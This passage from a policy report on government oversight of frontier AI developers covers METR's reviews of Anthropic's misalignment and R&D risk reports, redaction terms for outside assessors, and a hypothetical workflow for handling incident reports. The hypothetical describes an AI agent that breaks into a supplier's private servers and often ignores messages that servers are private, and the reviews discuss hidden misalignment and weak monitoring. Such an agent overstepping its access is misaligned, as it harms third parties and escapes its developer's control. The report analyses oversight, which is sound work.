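| Self-regulation with voluntary collaboration | Each company | Low | Low | Low |

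The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. Mitch and colleagues don't say which approach is best, but they think strict government standards may be warranted if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm. The second approach relies on companies wanting government contracts, so it would not affect a laboratory that sells nothing.

The FRONTIER bill comes closest to the first approach, but it leaves out in-person inspections and break-in tests by government hackers, which are two of that approach's best checks. A government tester who gains access to Model A's weights learns more about how well they are protected than any auditor who reads Developer X's security policy.

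### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on what checking can find comes from METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR started from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. In one section, Anthropic argues that the risk from *misalignment*, meaning models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend, was low. This conclusion depends partly on the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

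On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

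An official who read only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would miss that METR's reason for agreeing gets weaker with every more capable model. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than it did from the public evidence alone. Regulators should therefore get the full text of such reports.

This review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither.

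METR's second project was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

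METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's combined benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

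Staff estimates were much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right, because personal productivity is different from the progress of models, but a government that had received only the staff survey might have expected progress six times as fast as METR estimated.

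METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's claim that it saw no significant bottlenecks.

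Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending them on the grounds that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument against publication, but not against giving the evidence to a government office that can keep it secret.

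METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended on it. That right is worth copying into law. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, similarly stated that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Because of these statements, readers can give the two documents different weight.

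Even with this access, METR could not rule out a speed-up as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

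### Terms for outside assessors

Both reviews took place under older agreements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

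OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The word "narrow" in Anthropic's terms is important because the earlier agreement let the company redact anything non-public. The comparison with banks is also limited. A bank examiner works for a government agency with legal powers, and the bank can't end the arrangement. METR has no such powers. It's also now an assessor at both companies, so a mistake or leak at METR could affect both. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026, although it believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

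### Inside the government office

Suppose that Developer X's first notice about the supplier's server arrives at a federal office at 10:40 on 10 November. The office could handle it in five steps:

| Step | Time | Staff | Clearance | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Minutes | Duty officer, day and night | None for most reports | To receive and protect the notice |
| Triage | Same day | Engineer who can read logs, with an incident responder | At least one person cleared to consult intelligence agencies | To demand logs and order the company to preserve them |
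| Expert review | Days to weeks | AI testers and specialists in the threatened field | Depends on the subject; needed for most weapons questions | To test the model and interview staff |
| Decision | Hours once the review is done | Named senior official and a lawyer | Enough to read the whole file | To warn, require repairs or restrict a model |
| Reply | Within a week | The reviewer | None, if the reply leaves out secrets | To tell the company what the office decided |

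**Intake.** The duty officer calls the company on a number already on file to confirm that it sent the notice, because someone could send a fake one to get a rival's model shut down.

**Triage** starts with checking whether the danger is over and who else might be exposed. Developer X has stopped the agent but doesn't know whether other agents behaved the same way. The engineer therefore asks for the logs of all similar agents, which might reveal the second supplier before the company's own follow-up.

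**Expert review.** The testers try to reproduce the agent's behaviour and find that it often ignores messages that a server is private. The problem therefore extends beyond one wrong setting at one company.

**Decision.** Stopping the use of a model requires far more legal authority than warning other developers. Under the FRONTIER bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend Model A for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days on a full finding. The company could ask for a hearing, and violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. Two break-ins and 200 stolen records wouldn't justify a suspension. An official who decides on no further action should still record the reasons.

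The bill requires the under secretary to review every incident report from a developer, but sets no deadline and doesn't require a reply. The office should at least tell the developer what it did and which parts of the report were useful. Otherwise the developer's staff will reasonably conclude that nobody reads the reports, and put less work into the next one.

### How much capacity governments have

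The size of the office depends far more on the range of skills it needs and on covering night shifts than on the number of reports. The two-step system produced 518 short notices and 67 full reports a year. At half an hour per notice and three days per full report, reading them would take about 235 working days, or little more than one person's working year. But no single person understands computer intrusions, virology and model training, and covering one desk around the clock takes about five people.

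Deep assessments are also affordable, though finding the researchers is harder than paying them. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating that once a year at five companies would occupy three full-time researchers, plus managers and security staff.

California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It already has staff on duty at all hours, which helps it receive reports, but AI is a new subject for it. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum number of staff for the work, and only the attorney general can seek penalties. Competition for experts is also strong. One contributor to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others has since joined the California office, while another went to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI.

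The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three, because it can demand information and access, and the Commission can impose fines. The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on areas such as research funding and innovation, so far fewer could judge a frontier model's safety.

In the United States, CAISI has technical staff and testing agreements with five leading developers, but it has no power to make companies answer or to punish false statements. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, while METR, a nonprofit, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. The FRONTIER bill would not clearly close this funding gap, because its fees on developers would cover only the cost of administering their disclosure statements, not of reading their incident reports.

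### Measuring whether the system works

The office should measure *time to first decision* from when a notice arrives, not from when it considers the notice complete. It should also publish the longest delay, because a serious delay can be missed if only the median or mean is reported. If an office decides nine notices in a day each and the tenth takes 60 days, the median is one day and the mean is about seven, even though a dangerous report may have gone unread for two months.

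The *share of reports that led to action* needs a strict definition of action, which should include steps such as a warning, a required repair, a new test or a change to a rule, but not a request for more information. A very low share suggests the triggers are too broad or officials are timid. A share near 100% is also a bad sign, because it probably means companies report only what they can't hide. In the two-step example, about 17 of the 67 full reports concern serious incidents, so a share of around a quarter would be healthy.

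An office can test its own triage by mixing invented reports in with the real ones, much as TSA tests airport screeners with hidden weapons. It should also count how often it first heard of a serious incident from a journalist or a victim rather than from the developer.

Unreported incidents are hard to count, but comparing developers' reports with an independent audit gives an estimate. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, and auditors independently search the companies' logs and find 15, including 10 that the developers reported. The developers had reported two-thirds of what the auditors found. If they also reported two-thirds of all incidents, there were about 30 in total. The developers and auditors found 25 between them, so about five remain unknown. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent, but they rarely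 are, because an incident that is easy for an auditor to find is usually easy for the company to find too. The true number of missed incidents is therefore probably higher than the estimate.
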